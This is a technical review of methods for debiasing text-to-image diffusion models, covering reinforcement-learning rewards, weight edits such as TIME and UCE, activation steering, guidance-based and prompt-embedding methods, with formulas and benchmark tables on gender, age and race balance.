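Chen and colleagues published Fair-GRPO alongside the HoloFair benchmark. It keeps the GRPO procedure but replaces the preference score with a reward for showing people from groups that are rare in the current batch. The generator produces N images for a prompt, and classifiers label each one by gender, age and race. If N_k images fall into class k of an attribute, each of them receives:

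reward = log((N − N_k) / N_k)

The method then subtracts the average reward over that attribute's classes, so the reward is zero when every class has an equal share. It clips the result to between −5 and 5 and adds the results for the three attributes with equal weight. The table shows two examples with N = 10.

| Class | Images | Reward before centring | Reward after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
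| Men | 8 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Women | 2 | +1.39 | +1.39 |
| Largest of five race groups | 6 | −0.41 | −2.08 |
| Each of the other four | 1 | +2.20 | +0.52 |

Before the age reward is added, an image of a woman from one of the smaller race groups would get 1.39 + 0.52 = 1.91, and an image of a man from the largest group would get −3.47. The reward depends on the rest of the batch as well as the image. The same picture of a man would get +1.39 for gender if only two of the ten images showed men, so the generator can't keep scoring well by always drawing one kind of person. Because the method rewards each attribute separately, it doesn't aim for balance across combinations such as older Black women. A developer can target unequal shares by using log(N × p_k / N_k) instead, where p_k is the desired share of class k.

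Chen and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on six consumer graphics cards, using a pool of 10,000 prompts and 20 images per prompt. MGBI and its two components, ID for neutral prompts and CA₀.₁₀ for trigger words, improved in both models tested.

| Model | Version | ID | CA₀.₁₀ | MGBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Original | 0.732 | 0.371 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Fair-GRPO | 0.822 | 0.558 | 0.677 |
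| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Original | 0.671 | 0.640 | 0.655 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Fair-GRPO | 0.859 | 0.723 | 0.788 |

To see how much each attribute contributed, Chen and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with one reward at a time. MGBI reached 0.630 with the gender reward, 0.591 with race and 0.581 with age, compared with 0.677 with all three. Most of the gain from the gender reward probably came from trigger words, because the original model was already almost perfectly balanced by gender on neutral prompts, with an entropy of 0.987. For "aggressive", the original gender entropy was only 0.045, which means nearly every image showed the same gender. Chen and colleagues don't report separate scores for each attribute in this ablation, so it is unclear whether rewarding gender alone made age or race worse.

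The full method improved results for most trigger words, but not all. For "aggressive", gender entropy rose to 0.445. It fell from 0.402 to 0.307 for "successful", equivalent to moving from a 92/8 split to about 94/6, and from 0.837 to 0.742 for "professional". For both "successful" and "professional", age also became less varied, while race became more varied. An average score hides these losses, which affect two words people are likely to use when they want workplace pictures.

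### The same classifiers for training and testing

Chen and colleagues conclude that Fair-GRPO avoided reward hacking because MGBI rose together with the training reward. This is weak evidence because, according to their appendix, the classifiers that supply the reward also label the test images. If the generator had learned to produce faces that the classifiers mislabel, the reward and MGBI would still both rise. The test prompts were new, however, so the result shows that the effect carries over to other wording.

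The classifiers labelled all three attributes correctly in 89.7% of 518 test images, but those images came from generators that had not been trained against the classifiers. Shen and colleagues saw a mismatch between labels and faces when they tuned the denoising network, which Fair-GRPO also tunes in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The paper's quality scores can't test the claim because none of them measures a person's apparent gender, age or race. A proper test would require human labels or a classifier that was not used in training.

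### Multi-axis Max@K

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, did use outside judges, both for their own method and for a count-based reward modelled on Fair-GRPO. Their method rewards a set of images for containing at least one clear example of every target group. A classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for each group, and the value of a set of k images is:

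G = Σ_d max_i r_d(xᵢ)

Here r_d(xᵢ) is the score of image i for group d. The formula takes the best score for each group and adds these up. An image earns credit for a group only if removing it would lower that group's best score. Suppose a set contains three images:

| Image | White | Black | Asian | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 for White |
| B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 for Black |
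| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 for Asian |

The set is worth 0.90 + 0.15 + 0.60 = 1.65. A count-based reward would count image B as White and penalise it along with image A. Max@K gives B a little credit because it comes closest in the set to depicting a Black person. The method rescales each group's credits to a common size before adding them, which strengthens weak signals like this one. The rescaling could also amplify classifier noise, much as it amplifies trivial differences in preference scores.

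If every image belongs clearly to one group, and q_d is the probability of group d, the expected value of a set is:

E[G] = Σ_d [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

Each term is the chance that its group appears at least once. With two groups and k = 2, an 80/20 split gives 0.96 + 0.36 = 1.32, while a 50/50 split gives 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50. Equal shares give the highest sum for any k above 1. With k = 1 the sum is always 1, so varying the images does not raise it.

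Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 neutral prompts with 16 images each, using CLIP as the classifier. Each run took about 19 to 23 GPU-hours on H100s, compared with about 384 on older A100s for each of Shen and colleagues' experiments. They tested the model on 200 occupations, with CLIP and two judges that had played no part in training: the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL and a FairFace classifier. Their fairness score is one minus the bias score b that Jin and colleagues use, so higher is better. These are the results for five race groups:

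| Model | Version | CLIP (training reward) | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Original | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Count-based reward | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Max@K | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Original | 0.331 | 0.117 | 0.387 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Count-based reward | 0.397 | 0.198 | 0.474 |
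| FLUX.1-dev | Max@K | 0.473 | 0.287 | 0.581 |

According to both outside judges, the count-based reward helps a little and Max@K helps much more. This gives some support to the idea behind Fair-GRPO but doesn't confirm its reported scores, because the count-based version used a different classifier and different prompts.

Onoda and colleagues argue that counting is inadequate because it ignores partial evidence for rare groups and gives no credit for a group that is absent from the batch. Their version of the formula also fails when several groups are missing. It adds a constant of 10⁻⁶ to avoid dividing by zero, which gives an absent group a reward of about 16 before centring and inflates the average. If ten images split 5/3/2/0/0, every image ends up below −5 after centring, and clipping then gives all ten the same reward. This can't be the main reason for the weak results, because a variant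 that added up probabilities instead of counting labels, and so never reached zero, did no better. Singling out the best image for each group seems to matter more.

The fairness scores pool images from all 200 occupations, and the improvement within each occupation was much smaller. According to FairFace, a batch of 16 images contained 3.70 of the five race groups on average after Max@K, up from 3.32. All five appeared in 19% of batches, compared with 9% before training. If a generator produced equal shares for every prompt, all five would appear in 86% of batches. Many occupations must therefore still be strongly skewed in ways the pooled scores don't show. Even in the pooled images from one of the training runs, only 8.4% of the people were Black, up from 3.4%.

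The results also showed a mild sign of reward hacking. As Onoda and colleagues raised k from 5 to 13, the CLIP score rose from 0.664 to 0.703, while the FairFace score fell from 0.773 to 0.759 and the Qwen2.5-VL score from 0.642 to 0.629. They used k = 5, the number of groups, instead of the value with the highest reward. Removing the KL penalty did no visible harm in this experiment, as fairness rose slightly and PickScore stayed the same. Onoda and colleagues did no human evaluation, and they acknowledge that the method can't create groups the original model never draws.

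Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was already fairly balanced by gender on the test occupations before training, with a FairFace score of 0.823, equivalent to a 59/41 split. Training for gender balance lowered the score slightly with Max@K, to 0.808, and sharply with the count-based reward, to 0.600, or a 70/30 split.

The experiments on FLUX.1-dev suggest why. A sample of the neutral training prompts produced 91% women, but the test occupations produced 65% men. Balancing the neutral prompts therefore pushed the model towards drawing men. On the occupations, the count-based reward raised the share of men to 71%, while Max@K left it at 65%. The models had learned a general shift towards men instead of how to balance each prompt. When Onoda and colleagues trained on 1,000 prompts about other occupations, the FairFace score rose from 0.705 to 0.762 with the count-based reward and to 0.795 with Max@K.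 A developer therefore needs training prompts whose images are skewed in the same direction as those from users' prompts.

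## Editing associations and internal features in a trained model

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning adjust a generator gradually, over many batches of images. A developer can instead calculate new values for a few weights directly, or change some of the network's internal features while it generates an image. For either of these edits, the developer has to know where in the network a word such as "doctor" becomes associated with a gender.

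### How a word reaches the picture

Each cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes the embedding, c, of every token in the prompt (a word or part of a word) and multiplies it by two matrices to get a key and a value:

k = W_K c  and  v = W_V c

Each region of the partly generated image has a query. The layer compares that query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and gives the region a weighted average of the values. A word's key therefore affects how much the word influences each region, and its value determines what it adds.

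The keys and values depend only on the prompt's text, so they stay the same at every denoising step. Changing the two matrices that produce them therefore alters the effect of "doctor" at every step. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) uses this property in a method called TIME. The matrices make up 2.2% of the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoising network, and TIME edits them in about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

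TIME starts from a source prompt, such as "a doctor", and a destination prompt, such as "a female doctor". The text encoder mixes information between words, so the embedding of "doctor" in the second prompt, c*, already reflects the word "female". TIME looks for a new matrix W that treats the plain word like the gendered one without moving far from the old matrix:

minimise Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + λ × ‖W − W_old‖²

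A larger λ makes the edit weaker. Orgad and colleagues aim for a mixture of men and women, so they search for a separate λ for each profession, testing each value on generated images. The values they chose ranged from 0.01 for "housekeeper" to 1,000,000 for "clerk".

One study edited a model's gender associations for 35 professions, one at a time, and measured the gap between the shares of men and women in the generated images, from 0 at parity to 1 when every image shows the same gender. The average gap fell from 0.57 to 0.28 on prompts not used for the edits. The edits overshot for some professions, such as teachers, where the share of women fell from 84.8% to 35.2%, but had little effect on nurses, where it fell only from 100% to 92%. Prompts that named a gender mostly still worked. After edits towards women, requests for a man in the profession produced men 88.4% of the time, down from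 94%.

### The least-squares problem in Unified Concept Editing

TIME's λ penalty discourages all changes to the matrix equally, so it can't give special protection to "teacher" while "doctor" changes. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) added a list of protected concepts in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE). With E as the set of concepts to edit and P as the set to protect, the problem is:

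minimise Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum moves each edited concept towards a chosen new output, vᵢ*. The second penalises any change in the output of a protected concept. As in ordinary linear regression, setting the derivative to zero gives the best W directly:

W = (Σ_E vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) × (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The left bracket pairs each embedding with its desired output, which is new for edited concepts and unchanged for protected ones. The right bracket measures how much the embeddings overlap. Inverting it accounts for that overlap, so that two similar words such as "doctor" and "physician" don't count as completely separate evidence.

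The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings cover every direction in the embedding space. A short list can't do this, so Gandikota and colleagues add one protected vector along each coordinate axis. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from generators, treats this addition as a third term in the problem and notes that it also helps preserve other concepts. If P contains only these axis vectors, UCE reduces to TIME.

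For debiasing, the new output is the old one plus adjustable amounts of each attribute:

vᵢ* = W_old (cᵢ + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₚaₚ)

Here a₁ to aₚ are the embeddings of words such as "male" and "female", or of several racial groups. The formula doesn't give the right values of α, so UCE finds them by trial:

1. The model generates test images for every profession on the edit list, and CLIP labels them.
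2. If all the shares for a profession are within five percentage points of the target, the profession moves to the protected list.
3. For each remaining profession, the algorithm sets every α in proportion to the gap between the target share and the current share.
4. It solves for new matrices and returns to the first step, until the edit list is empty.

If 11% of the doctors are women and the target is 50%, "female" gets a weight of 0.39η and "male" gets −0.39η, where η is a step size. The published pseudocode subtracts the target from the current share instead. With a positive η, that would increase the skew, so the sign is probably a misprint.

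Gandikota and colleagues tested the result with 250 images per profession. The table shows the same gap measure as before, where 0 is parity.

| Profession | Original | TIME | TIME with protected list | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Clerk | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
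| Writer | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Average of all professions | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The average improvement is equivalent to moving from an 84/16 split to 61/39. As with Fair-GRPO, Gandikota and colleagues used the same classifier, here CLIP, to guide the method and evaluate the result. For race, they showed example images but did not report each group's share, because they considered automatic race labels too unreliable.

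The five-point tolerance corresponds to a gap of 0.10, but 26 of the 36 professions in the full results ended with a larger gap. Editing may have used too few images to measure the shares reliably, or later edits may have disturbed professions that had already reached the target. "Counselor" started within the tolerance and should have gone straight onto the protected list, yet it ended at about 70/30.

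### Leakage to other words

The formula shows why editing one word also changes the output for others. Suppose a developer edits only "doctor", using TIME's general penalty and embeddings scaled to length 1. The output for any other word then shifts by the change for "doctor" multiplied by the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. If the similarity is 0.6, the output shifts 60% as far in the same direction.

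Protecting one neighbouring concept from an edit can make the edit affect another more. Suppose "doctor" has a similarity of 0.7 to "surgeon" and 0.6 to "nurse", but the similarity between "surgeon" and "nurse" is only 0.2. If the developer protects "surgeon" and the general penalty is very weak, "nurse" moves about 90% as far as "doctor", compared with 60% without that protection. This happens because the edit must then act on what distinguishes "doctor" from "surgeon", and in this example "nurse" shares much of that.

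Some leakage is useful, as when Orgad and colleagues edited "physician" and the change carried over to "surgeon" and "neurologist". But editing "software developer" to produce more women also produced more women for "CEO", which makes it hard to set the right strength for each profession. Editing all the professions together left the average gap at 0.48, compared with 0.28 for separate edits, perhaps partly because the joint edit used a single λ for every profession.

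They also measured leakage with everyday edits, such as making dogs green and checking whether cats stayed the same. The unedited model gave the expected result for these neighbouring prompts 90% of the time. This fell to 68% after single edits and to 47% after 82 edits at once, although the last test used a different λ and a slightly different set of edits.

A protected list may need to be long. In a separate experiment, Gandikota and colleagues removed the styles of 10 artists. They had to protect at least 500 artists to keep changes close to zero in the styles of 100 others that they had neither removed nor protected. A list of professions also omits other words that can trigger bias. Stable Diffusion drew men in 50% of its images of a "person" but 88% of those of a "successful person".

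The order of edits may also affect the result, because professions that reach the target early join the protected list and constrain the remaining edits. Gandikota and colleagues designed the growing list to reduce interference, but they don't compare different orders.

Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) argue in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* that editing only one component is a mistake. If a developer edits only the denoising network, the text encoder still places "nurse" closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". If the developer edits only the encoder, the denoising network receives embeddings it didn't learn to interpret, and more images become incoherent. Like Fair Mapping, their method, CO-ALIGN, aims to make the neutral prompt equally distant from each group's prompt, but it trains the encoder first and then the denoising network. They found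 that aligning one concept also shifts similar concepts, even when both components are edited.

Later fine-tuning might undo an edit. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied UCE to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it, usually on 1,220 anime images. They conclude that fine-tuning weakens gender edits. For chief executives, their gender figure fell from 0.88 to 0.50 after the edit, then rose to 0.70 after full fine-tuning. The paper defines this figure as a distance from parity, but the results make more sense if it is the share of one gender, with 0.50 as parity. The average change after full fine-tuning was 0.115. With 30 images per profession, two independent batches would differ by about 0.10 by chance alone, so the evidence for a reversal is weak.

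### Finding and scaling features with DiffLens

*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiffLens, which changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it generates an image, without changing its weights. It does this at the bottleneck, the narrow middle layer of a U-Net. U-Nets, the network design in older versions of Stable Diffusion, compress the picture down to this layer and then expand it.

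A single neuron in that layer often responds to several unrelated things. DiffLens therefore trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations h as a longer list of features s, most of them zero:

s = TopK(W_enc (h − b))  and  h ≈ W_dec s + b

TopK keeps the k largest of the autoencoder's features (5,120 in total for Stable Diffusion) and sets the rest to zero. Forcing the autoencoder to rebuild h from a few active features encourages each feature to stand for something more specific.

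The next step is to find the features tied to an attribute. A small classifier, F, estimates from the features how likely the image is to show, for example, a woman. Each feature then gets an attribution score:

Sᵢ = (sᵢ − sᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + r(s − s′))/∂sᵢ dr

The calculation moves all the features from a baseline s′ to their actual values and adds up how strongly the classifier responds to feature i along the way. DiffLens totals each feature's scores over 1,000 generated images and, in the main setting, selects the 30 features with the highest totals.

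During generation, it multiplies the selected features by a factor β and adds only the resulting difference back to the activations:

h_new = h + W_dec (s_new − s)

To balance an attribute, DiffLens picks one group for each batch, with equal probability, and amplifies that group's features. The amplification strength, β, was between 1.4 and 1.5 for gender, 3 for old people and 5 for Black people.

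Shi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on four occupations (doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist), with 500 images for each. The table gives fairness discrepancy (FD), where lower is better.

| Version | Gender (2 groups) | Age (3 groups) | Race (4 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Fine-tuned model of Shen and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |

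For gender, this is equivalent to moving from a 90/10 split to about 53/47. The race result is much weaker, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some racial features are hard to identify. Their FD averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting labels, so generating more androgynous faces would lower it too.

An experiment on a generator of celebrity faces separated the contributions of the autoencoder and the attribution scores. The original FD for gender was 0.226. Choosing autoencoder features by how active they were raised it to 0.303, while choosing them by attribution lowered it to 0.002. Applying attribution to the original neurons lowered FD to 0.072 but visibly distorted the images. Attribution therefore accounts for most of the improvement in balance, and the autoencoder mainly limits unwanted changes.

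Features can still carry more than one meaning. Shi and colleagues found a feature for a side pose that was tied to both age and gender, because older men often appeared in that pose. Gender was also spread over several features, including short hair and moustaches. Amplifying such features can produce the intended share of men but make their depiction more stereotypical. In some examples, gender and pose change separately, but Shi and colleagues don't measure how often this works.

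### FairFlow and transformer-based generators

UCE should work on any architecture with linear cross-attention matrices, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). SDXL has such matrices, but He and colleagues sometimes got grey, noisy images when they tried UCE on it, and they left it out of their comparison.

FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 process words and image regions together in a stack of transformer layers, so the two can influence each other. After the first layer, the representation of "doctor" depends partly on the developing image, so its keys and values are no longer fixed by the text alone. These models also lack the U-Net bottleneck that DiffLens uses.

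In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that most affect the gender and race of people in images from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They ran pairs of prompts with the same occupation and starting noise but a different gender or race, then copied one layer's image features from the second run into the first during roughly the first 30% of the noise schedule. If the first picture came to resemble the second, that layer probably helped to carry the attribute. The score for this effect was highest at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev, and at layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3.

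Attention patterns suggest that the earliest of these "hub" layers set out the overall structure, that layer 18 in FLUX.1-dev and layer 3 in Stable Diffusion 3 draw most strongly on the attribute word, and that later ones spread the result across the picture. But the layer scores measure the similarity of whole images, so a change of background could also affect them. The paired prompts also name the attribute, whereas a stereotype appears when a prompt leaves it out.

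Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found signs of a feedback loop between text and image features in Stable Diffusion 3. Early in generation, the internal text features of a neutral prompt moved closer to those of the stereotyped version. When they changed only the image features, the text features moved away from the stereotype. The second result is stronger evidence that the image influences the text features, because the first shift could have happened without the image.

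FairFlow uses the hub layers to counter the stereotype. For each group and hub layer, it trains a steering vector, u, that makes the features and predictions for one prompt resemble those for its counterpart. A penalty keeps the vector short so that it picks up fewer differences in lighting or background. During the same early part of generation, FairFlow adds the vector to the image features and restores their original length:

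h_new = (h + αu) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + αu‖

The weights don't change, and a developer sets the target shares by choosing how often to apply each group's vector.

Tests on Stable Diffusion 3 show how much the choice of layer matters. A score of 1 means equal shares.

| Intervention | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Trained vectors at the bottom layers | 0.303 | 0.290 |
| Trained vectors at random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 |
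| Trained vectors at the hub layers | 0.597 | 0.656 |
| Raw feature differences instead of trained vectors | 0.090 | 0.183 |

The hub layers gave the best results, but randomly chosen layers gave about two-thirds as much improvement. Control over gender and race is therefore stronger in the hub layers, but other layers have some too. Training the vectors mattered more than the choice of layers, since raw differences between the two runs had almost no effect.

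## Steering each image while it is generated

FairFlow and DiffLens leave a generator's weights unchanged, but both require a developer to first find and train features inside the network. Almost every text-to-image model also has two simpler controls: guidance, the correction that the sampler applies at each step, and the embedding of the prompt. A developer can influence who appears in each image by setting either control separately for that image.

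### Guidance towards a drawn attribute

The usual correction, called classifier-free guidance, is w times the difference between the noise predictions for the half-finished image x with the prompt c and with an empty prompt ∅. Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich, Brack and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a similar term for a demographic attribute. For each image, the system draws an attribute a from the target distribution, for example "male person" or "female person" with equal probability, and steers towards it. In simplified form:

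guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + w × [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)] + v × [ε(x, a) − ε(x, ∅)]

The developer describes the attribute in words, so the method needs no labelled images, and the target can have any proportions.

Under idealised assumptions, this sampler generates images with probability proportional to p(x) × p(c | x)^w × p(a | x)^v. Suppose a model generates 19 female nurses for every male one, and a picture of a man fits "male person" 50 times as well as a picture of a woman. When the system selects "male person", a strength of v = 1 gives 50 men for every 19 women, or 72% men. With v = 2, the share of men exceeds 99%. A more skewed prompt therefore needs stronger guidance, and no strength is enough if the model never generates men.

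The random draw is essential. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) tested DeCoDi, a method without a random draw. It steers every image away from a description of the majority group by subtracting a guidance term. They generated 200 images per occupation with SDXL, with and without DeCoDi, and two people labelled all the images. The table gives the combined labels and the fairness discrepancy (FD) from equal shares, calculated from those labels.

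| Prompt | Original shares | Shares with DeCoDi | FD before | FD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 99.5% women | 13% women | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Firefighter | 88.5% white, 9.75% Black, 1.75% Indian, 0% Asian | 11.25% white, 46.75% Black, 41.25% Indian, 0.75% Asian | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| CEO | 55.75% elderly, 43% middle-aged, 1.25% young | 0.5% elderly, 12% middle-aged, 87.5% young | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The generated nurses went from nearly all women to mostly men. The ages of the chief executives ended up further from equal shares than before, because the method replaced one dominant age group with another. Weaker steering might have worked better, but the right strength would differ for each prompt.

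Kupssinskü and colleagues' formula needs a third noise prediction in most steps, in addition to the usual two. This increases network computation by up to 50%, although they describe the extra computation as negligible. An attribute term like Fair Diffusion's requires the same extra computation.

### FairT2I and the list of attributes

Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, put this approach into a general form. They start from the identity that splits a model's output into a share factor, p(a | prompt), and a depiction factor. Training fixes the share factor implicitly, and FairT2I replaces it with a distribution that the developer chooses:

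q(a) = exp(s(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(s(b)/T)

Here s(a) is a score for each group, and the temperature T controls how much the scores matter. If the scores are the logarithms of workforce shares, T = 1 reproduces those shares and a very large T gives parity. For an occupation in which 25% of workers are women, T = 2 gives a target of about 37% women.

At each step, the exact correction is a weighted average of the corrections for each group, with weights that depend on which group the half-finished image already resembles. Sakurai and Sato remove that dependence in their derivation by assuming that the image carries no information about the attribute once the prompt is known. This can't be literally true of a portrait. A sampler that averaged the corrections with fixed weights would pull each face towards every group at once.

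In practice, FairT2I avoids the problem by drawing one attribute for each image and adding it to the prompt in words such as "gender: non-binary". By the same identity, this produces exactly the chosen shares if each image shows the attribute drawn for it.

A large language model selects the attributes to vary by listing the properties that the prompt leaves open, along with their possible values. Sakurai and Sato tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in this role with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, drawing all listed values with equal probability. Twenty people rated grids of nine images on a scale from 1 to 5. For occupations, the average diversity rating rose from 2.79 to 3.92 with GPT-4o and to 3.75 with DeepSeek-V3. Image quality stayed about the same, but the rating for following the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79 with GPT-4o and to 3.93 with DeepSeek-V3.

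The list also determines the target. If it contains "male", "female" and "non-binary", sampling them equally means requesting a non-binary person in a third of the images. Leaving out a group is worse, because the system can't sample a value that is missing from the list. DeepSeek-V3 listed only one gender for 35 of the 131 occupations, although it was instructed to list all the options and to drop any attribute with a single value.

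Sakurai and Sato labelled each image by comparing it with reference portraits of known ethnicity and gender. In the original images of nurses, the five most common groups were all women and made up about 95% of the images. With DeepSeek-V3, the top five were still all women, at 94%, and the main change was in ethnicity.

A list can also contain attributes irrelevant to the prompt. For the word "inspiration", GPT-4o listed gender, race, age and profession, among others, and the resulting pictures no longer conveyed inspiration. Sakurai and Sato blame the example in the model's instructions, which included gender, race and age.

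### Independent draws and whole batches

Independent draws produce the target shares on average, but individual users see small sets. With 50/50 draws, the chance that four images all show the same gender is:

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

If each image is independently equally likely to show a man or a woman, only three in eight sets of four images will contain exactly two men and two women. A developer can guarantee an even split of labels by shuffling two "male" and two "female" labels and giving one to each image. This doesn't help if the generator produces images that don't match their labels, so a more reliable system has to check the images as they form.

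Balancing Act (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, CVPR 2024) makes this check. A small predictor, trained on labelled examples, uses the generator's internal activations to estimate each unfinished image's attribute. The method averages these estimates over the batch, measures the distance from the target distribution, and changes the images to reduce it. Because the distance is measured for the whole batch, if there are too many women, the method pushes every image towards showing a man, including images that could have stayed as they were.

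*Debias Anything*, released in October 2026, also corrects a whole batch but gives each image its own goal. It doesn't need attribute labels either. The user describes each group in a sentence, such as "a photo of a young person", and supplies a neutral sentence, "a photo of a person". SigLIP 2, an encoder similar to CLIP, turns the sentences into embeddings. With tₖ as the embedding for group k and t₀ as the neutral one, the group's direction is:

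Δₖ = (tₖ − t₀) / ‖tₖ − t₀‖

The score of image i for group k is Sᵢₖ = mᵢ · Δₖ, where mᵢ is the predicted embedding of the finished image. At each guided step, the method does the following:

1. A small network called an adapter predicts mᵢ from the generator's internal activations.
2. An assignment procedure gives every image a group. It fills fixed quotas, such as 50 men and 50 women in a batch of 100, and maximises the total score.
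3. Guidance moves each image towards its assigned group.

The assignment resembles the target labels that Shen and colleagues used for fine-tuning, but it steers the images directly and can change from step to step.

The adapter is useful because SigLIP 2 is designed for clean images. Early in generation, the usual estimate of the finished image is a blurred average of many possibilities, which is hard to classify. In a test on celebrity faces, the target was eyeglasses in half the images. At the same guidance strength, FD fell from 0.614 to 0.156 with the adapter, but only to 0.489 when SigLIP 2 classified the blurred estimates. For gender, which was nearly balanced from the start, the adapter made no clear difference.

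The next table compares the two batch methods by FD. The results for CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity faces, come from *Debias Anything*. The Balancing Act figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 come from tests by Shi and colleagues, and *Debias Anything* used the same four occupations.

| Generator | Attribute | Original | Balancing Act | *Debias Anything* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ faces | Gender | 0.257 | 0.043 | 0.008 |
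| CelebA-HQ faces | Race (2 groups) | 0.606 | 0.182 | 0.008 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | 0.564 | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Age (3 groups) | 0.752 | 0.506 | 0.206 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Race (4 groups) | 0.558 | 0.544 | 0.195 |

Both methods worked much better on the face generator than on Stable Diffusion. DiffLens, which needs labels, still came closer to parity on Stable Diffusion for gender and age, but not for race.

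The gender average for *Debias Anything* hides large differences between occupations. Women made up 51% of the doctors and 57% of the firefighters, but 71% of the nurses and 77% of the receptionists. *Debias Anything* attributes this to the original model, which draws almost no men as nurses or receptionists, and this limits what guidance can do. The age figures may overstate the remaining skew, because the classifier's youngest group ends at 19 and guidance towards "a young person" probably produces many people in their twenties.

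Stronger guidance brought the shares closer to the target but damaged the images. In the eyeglasses test, tripling the guidance strength that gave the best image quality cut FD from 0.320 to 0.156 but raised FID from 11.6 to 21.2. Guidance also reduced variety, and in one set of six faces it turned every head to the front. *Debias Anything* therefore adds a second term that rewards less typical images. The method adds some noise back to the estimated image, denoises it again, and measures how far its embedding moves. The embeddings of typical images move little, so guiding generation towards larger movements leads to rarer images.

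For Stable Diffusion, generating the training images took 6.2 hours and training the adapter took 11 hours on one A100 GPU, far less than Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning required. Generating 2,000 guided images then took 37 minutes, or about 1.1 seconds each. The adapter doesn't need retraining for a new attribute. But its training images came from only 20 prompts, which covered "a person" and the same four occupations as the test, so it is unclear how well the adapter works for other prompts.

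Batches also require memory. The Stable Diffusion test processed 100 images of a single prompt together on a 40 GB card. A quota of this kind does not help a user who requests one image at a time, unless the system tracks what it generated earlier.

### Changing the prompt's embedding

A developer can change the generator's input embedding instead of adding a guidance term. The ordinary guidance formula then steers the image towards the new embedding without an extra noise prediction.

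ITI-GEN, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds learned tokens to the prompt. The developer collects reference photographs of each group, which can show attributes such as skin tone more precisely than words can. Training adjusts a few token embeddings per group so that the difference between two groups' prompts points in the same direction in CLIP's embedding space as the difference between their photographs. Another loss term keeps the new prompts close to the original. During generation, the system uses each group's tokens in the target proportion. The tokens may also encode other traits that a group's photographs share.

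Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, remove information from the embedding instead. They start with prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and look for a projection matrix P that minimises:

−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ × ‖BP‖²

Σ describes how the prompt embeddings vary, so the first term preserves differences in meaning between prompts. The rows of B represent the groups, so the second term penalises any group information that remains after the projection. The system then replaces each embedding e with PPᵀe. To correct gender and race bias together, Fu and colleagues treat every combination, such as "Asian female", as a separate group and compute a single projection.

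Removing the gender from a prompt tends to produce androgynous faces. Fu and colleagues therefore add some group information back:

e″ = PPᵀe + η × δ × ν_g

ν_g points from the average of all the training prompts to the average for group g. The amount δ is drawn at random from how far that group's own prompts extend in this direction, and η sets the overall strength.

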